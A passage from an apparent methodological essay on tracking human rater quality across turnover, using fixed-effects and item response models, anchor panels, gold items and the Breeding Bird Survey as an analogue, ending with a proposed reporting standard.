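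A developer can at least calculate how different the leavers would have to be to overturn its conclusion. In a simulated medical example, *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* put this tipping point at about 30 points for an estimated effect of 4.3, so the result was hard to overturn. In the drop-out example, a claim that the cohort had lost less than 3 points would be easy to overturn, because it would be false if the 40 leavers averaged 80% or lower, only 3.3 points below the raters who stayed.

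### Separating raters, tasks and periods

Instead of reweighting averages, a developer can fit a model to the individual scores:

$$q_{ijt} = a_i + b_j + c_t + e_{ijt}$$

Here $a_i$ is rater $i$'s usual level, $b_j$ is how easy task $j$ is, $c_t$ is whatever changed for everyone in period $t$, and $e_{ijt}$ is random variation. An improvement shared by all raters appears in $c_t$. The developer needs to know which rater did which task and when. Anthropic's red-team analysis used a model of this general kind, with a separate baseline for each attacker.

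The following records show how the model connects two quarters, assuming for now that the tasks are equally hard:

| | Quarter 1 | Quarter 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 90% | – |
| Rater B | 80% | 77% |
| Rater C | – | 95% |
| Average | 85% | 86% |

Only B worked in both quarters, and B's score fell by 3 points. The model therefore estimates that C would have scored 98% in the first quarter, 8 points more than A did. The average rose by a point because C replaced A, even though worse conditions or performance lowered scores by 3 points.

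Without B, the records would show only A at 90% and C at 95%. C might be 5 points better than A, or everyone might have improved by 5 points, and no statistical method could distinguish these explanations. Adding more people who worked in only one quarter wouldn't help.

To separate the effects of raters, tasks and periods on scores, the developer needs some raters and some tasks that appear in both quarters, with enough overlap between raters' tasks within each quarter to connect the scores. If the quarters share raters but no tasks, a returning rater's score may fall because the tasks became harder. If they share tasks but no raters, the developer can compare the two groups on the same material, but a higher score could still come from better raters or better working conditions. If they share neither, the developer has nothing to connect the two sets of scores.

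A single shared rater gives an unreliable estimate of the change between quarters. With 100 gold items a quarter, chance alone would typically move B's measured change by almost 6 points, compared with about 0.6 for the average change of 80 such raters. The raters who stay also need to be typical. If only tired veterans work in both quarters, the model treats the decline from their fatigue as a change affecting everyone, and overestimates how good the newcomers are.

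The model also assumes that each rater's level stays constant apart from changes that everyone shares. But *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* found that accuracy can drift within a single session, even for someone who passed 8 of 10 attention checks. This person was chosen because of the drift, so the example doesn't show how common such changes are. Adding a separate learning curve doesn't fully solve the problem, because steady effects of tenure, joining date and calendar time still can't be separated.

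### Forecasters who choose their own questions

Adding up points can produce impossible scores, such as 103%. Item response models, which come from educational testing, avoid this by working with the odds of a correct answer. The simplest, the Rasch model, is

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = \theta_i - \delta_j$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the chance that person $i$ answers item $j$ correctly, $\theta_i$ is the person's ability and $\delta_j$ is the item's difficulty. If two people each answer 80% of their items correctly, but one had items of difficulty −1 and the other items of difficulty +1, their estimated abilities are 0.39 and 2.39. On an item of difficulty 0, the first should be right about 60% of the time and the second about 92%.

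The model can learn how difficult each item is only if people's choices of items overlap. *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues) applies the approach to the Good Judgment Project. Two forecasters who share no questions can still be compared if other people's answers connect their questions. The paper suggests giving newcomers some practice questions that everyone else has answered, or relying on a core group that answers everything.

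Forecasters gave probabilities and could update them, so Merkle and colleagues modelled the probability given to the outcome that happened, and let questions become easier as the deadline approached. They held out 30% of the forecasts and used the model to predict them. The full model explained about 43% of the variation in the held-out forecasts, compared with 15% for a model using only the question and 5% for one using only the forecaster, so the question was more informative than the forecaster's identity.

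They also estimated the ability of new forecasters from just ten forecasts each. These estimates correlated at 0.73 with estimates from later forecasts, compared with 0.59 for standardised Brier scores and 0.48 for raw ones. Each measure was tested only against its own later value, so the higher correlation shows that the model's estimates were more consistent, not necessarily that they were closer to true skill. The model also rewards bold forecasts and penalises confident mistakes only lightly, so the forecaster it ranked highest did not have the best Brier score.

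These tests didn't cover people who answer only a few questions of their choice. Of 1,593 participants, Merkle and colleagues used 241 who had answered nearly all of the 133 questions, because the model's estimates can be wrong when good forecasters pick easy questions. In a follow-up, *A neglected dimension of good forecasting judgment* (2017), Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues added people's choices of questions to the model and found that good forecasters tended to answer more questions. Raters who can skip tasks create the same difficulty, so a developer should record which tasks they skip as well as what they answer.

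Results can also depend heavily on which other variables the model includes. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* reanalysed the tournament's first two years with item response models. In its best-fitting models, which controlled for additional variables, the apparent benefits of teamwork and training were much smaller and in some cases reversed. A developer should therefore show its trend under several reasonable models, especially if the trend depends on one of them.

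### Anchors

An anchor is a set of items or people that the developer keeps constant to distinguish changes in its raters from changes in how it measures them.

Hidden gold items drawn from a fixed bank are the simplest anchor. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends similar calibration tasks, along with periodic audits, for annotators whose labels change over time. But gold items mostly cover clear cases, so they may miss a decline in judgment on close ones.

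For close cases, the developer can have this year's raters judge a random sample of last year's items without seeing the old answers, then compare the disagreement with what is normal. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compared the scores that individual annotators gave to similar prompts. The typical annotator's scores differed by at least 15 points for more than half of these pairs in the PRISM dataset and about a third in PluriHarms. Similar prompts can deserve different scores, but much of the variation may be noise. If last year's raters agreed with each other 70% of the time and this year's raters agree with the old answers 66% of the time, only the 4-percentage-point difference needs explaining.

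A small reference panel can measure whether the tasks have become harder. If $P_t$ is the panel's score on the tasks from period $t$, the adjusted change is

$$\Delta Q_{\text{adj}} = (Q_2 - Q_1) - (P_2 - P_1)$$

In the example pool, the 80 stayers' score fell from 85.6% to 83.6%. If a panel's score also falls two points, from 94% on the first quarter's tasks to 92% on the second's, the adjusted change is zero, and harder tasks could explain the whole decline.

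This assumes that harder tasks lower the panel's and the raters' scores equally, which may be false if the panel is much more skilled. It also assumes that the panel hasn't changed. To make sure of this, the developer can have the panel rate tasks from both quarters in the same week, in random order. With ten people rating 100 tasks from each quarter, chance would typically move the difference by about 1.1 points, or about 0.6 with 400 tasks from each quarter.

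### Leaked and visible gold items

If answers to gold items leak steadily, raters will seem to be learning steadily. If raters get 80% of unfamiliar items right and the answers to another 5% of the bank leak each quarter, their measured accuracy will rise by one percentage point a quarter, or 4 points a year, without any real improvement.

Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues warn in *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* that crowd workers can use browser plugins to share which tasks are gold. Besides comparing scores on old and new gold items, the developer can check whether raters answer the old ones much faster.

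Some developers reveal gold items on purpose to teach raters. Hettiachchi and colleagues tested this on MTurk, where workers drew boxes around faces in photographs. After certain images, workers saw the correct boxes and their own accuracy. The scores show how closely their boxes matched the correct ones:

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| No visible gold | 73.7% |
| Visible gold at regular intervals | 75.5% |
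| Visible gold with quality tiers, bonuses and blocking | 79.3% |

Quality declined as workers completed more tasks when visible gold was absent or appeared only at the start, but stayed steady when it appeared regularly. The feedback and consequences probably changed how people worked. But many workers also left after a few tasks once they encountered the visible checks, which Hettiachchi and colleagues considered a benefit. Some of the gain may therefore be survivorship, and averages over submissions can't separate that from changes in how people worked.

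A developer that introduces visible gold halfway through the year may get better data, but its scores before and after the change were not measured under the same conditions. It can use one set of items for teaching and keep another hidden for measuring the trend. Any jump in scores on the hidden items would then reflect a change in the work or in who is doing it, not just familiarity with the teaching items.

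### The North American Breeding Bird Survey

Ecologists have faced the same problem for decades. Since 1966, volunteers have counted birds along fixed roadside routes in the United States and Canada. One observer counts every bird they see or hear in three minutes at each of 50 stops on a route. If 100 birds live near a route and one observer notices 40 while their successor notices 50, the count rises by 25% even though the population has not changed.

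Sauer, Peterjohn and Link (1994), in *Observer Differences in the North American Breeding Bird Survey*, examined how such changes had affected trends up to 1991. Of 2,293 routes surveyed in more than five years, only 367 had kept a single observer. The others had between 2 and 11. The researchers used a model that gives each observer on a route a separate level but assumes a common trend:

$$\ln(C_t + 0.5) = b_0 t + \sum_i b_i O_{it}$$

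Here $C_t$ is the number of birds counted in year $t$, $b_0$ is the trend, $O_{it}$ is 1 if observer $i$ did the count that year and 0 otherwise, and $b_i$ is that observer's level. Adding 0.5 lets the model include years when the count was zero.

They estimated trends with and without the observer terms. The figures show the share of species whose populations appeared to be rising:

| Species | Without observer terms | With observer terms |
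|---|---|---|
| All 409 species | 66.7% | 52.1% |
| Neotropical migrants | 73.3% | 58.3% |
| Short-distance migrants | 64.7% | 46.6% |
| Permanent residents | 61.0% | 49.2% |
| Grassland nesters | 28.6% | 23.8% |

The total number of species with a rising trend fell by about 60. Turnover among observers had made bird populations look healthier than they were.

In its early years, the survey struggled to find people who could identify birds by song. Sauer and colleagues also speculate that screening improved the pool, because coordinators were more likely to question a new observer whose count fell below the previous observer's than one whose count rose above it. A developer that questions only low-scoring new raters could cause the same kind of drift.

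The evidence for a general bias is strong. Observers who started later recorded more species than others on the same route, with a correlation of 0.50 between starting year and relative performance. It is less clear which species were affected, because two tests of whether later observers counted more gave almost unrelated results for individual species.

Observer terms have drawbacks too. They make the trend less precise if observers don't really differ, and they make it hard to detect a real change that coincides with a new observer. When a new observer took over a route, the average gap between counts was 2.67 years, compared with 1.08 when the same person continued. If a population crashed during that gap, the model could wrongly attribute much of the crash to a difference between observers.

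A constant level for each observer also doesn't allow for learning. Kendall, Peterjohn and Sauer (1996), in *First-time observer effects in the North American Breeding Bird Survey*, dropped each observer's first year on a route. This lowered the average unweighted trend for 415 of 459 species (90%). When they weighted routes by precision, dropping the first year lowered the trend for only 66% of species, and the differences were generally small. A developer can run the same check by leaving out each rater's first month.

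The closest parallel in AI is red teaming. The bird survey's method would correct for changes in the team if enough attackers worked on successive versions of the model and each attacker's skill stayed about the same.

### A reporting standard for rater quality

A developer that publishes a trend in rater quality should include five more items alongside the pool average. In the earlier example, where the average rose from 82.5% to 83.9%, they could look like this, with the panel's scores taken from the illustration above:

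| Item | Example | Cost | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of stayers, leavers and joiners | 80, 20 and 20 | A permanent ID for each rater | How much of the pool changed |
| Decomposition, with its reference | Stayers −1.6, joiners +0.5, leavers +2.5, against the old average | Individual scores and workloads | Whether turnover caused the rise |
| Fixed-cohort line | 85.6% to 83.6% for the 80 stayers | Up to 2,000 extra judgments, if each leaver takes a final 100-item test | Whether the same people's scores changed |
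| Anchor line | Panel: 94% to 92% | 8,000 panel judgments, for ten people rating 400 tasks from each quarter | Whether the tasks became harder |
| Log of tier changes | None | A dated note for each change, and averages under both sets of tiers for one quarter | Whether retiering moved the tier averages |

The fixed-cohort line should also show the number of people tested in each period. If the developer tests raters who have left, it should show the average for the whole original cohort next to the average for those who stayed. The anchor line should note any change to the gold bank, answer key or panel, because such a change can look like a change in quality.

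Vendors can provide all of this without naming anyone, although in a very small pool the decomposition could reveal one person's score. Combining several quarters would avoid that.

A developer with little money should start with permanent IDs, saved scores and the tier log. It can later calculate the decomposition and have a panel rate saved tasks, but it may never be able to reconstruct who was in which tier or test people who left two years ago.
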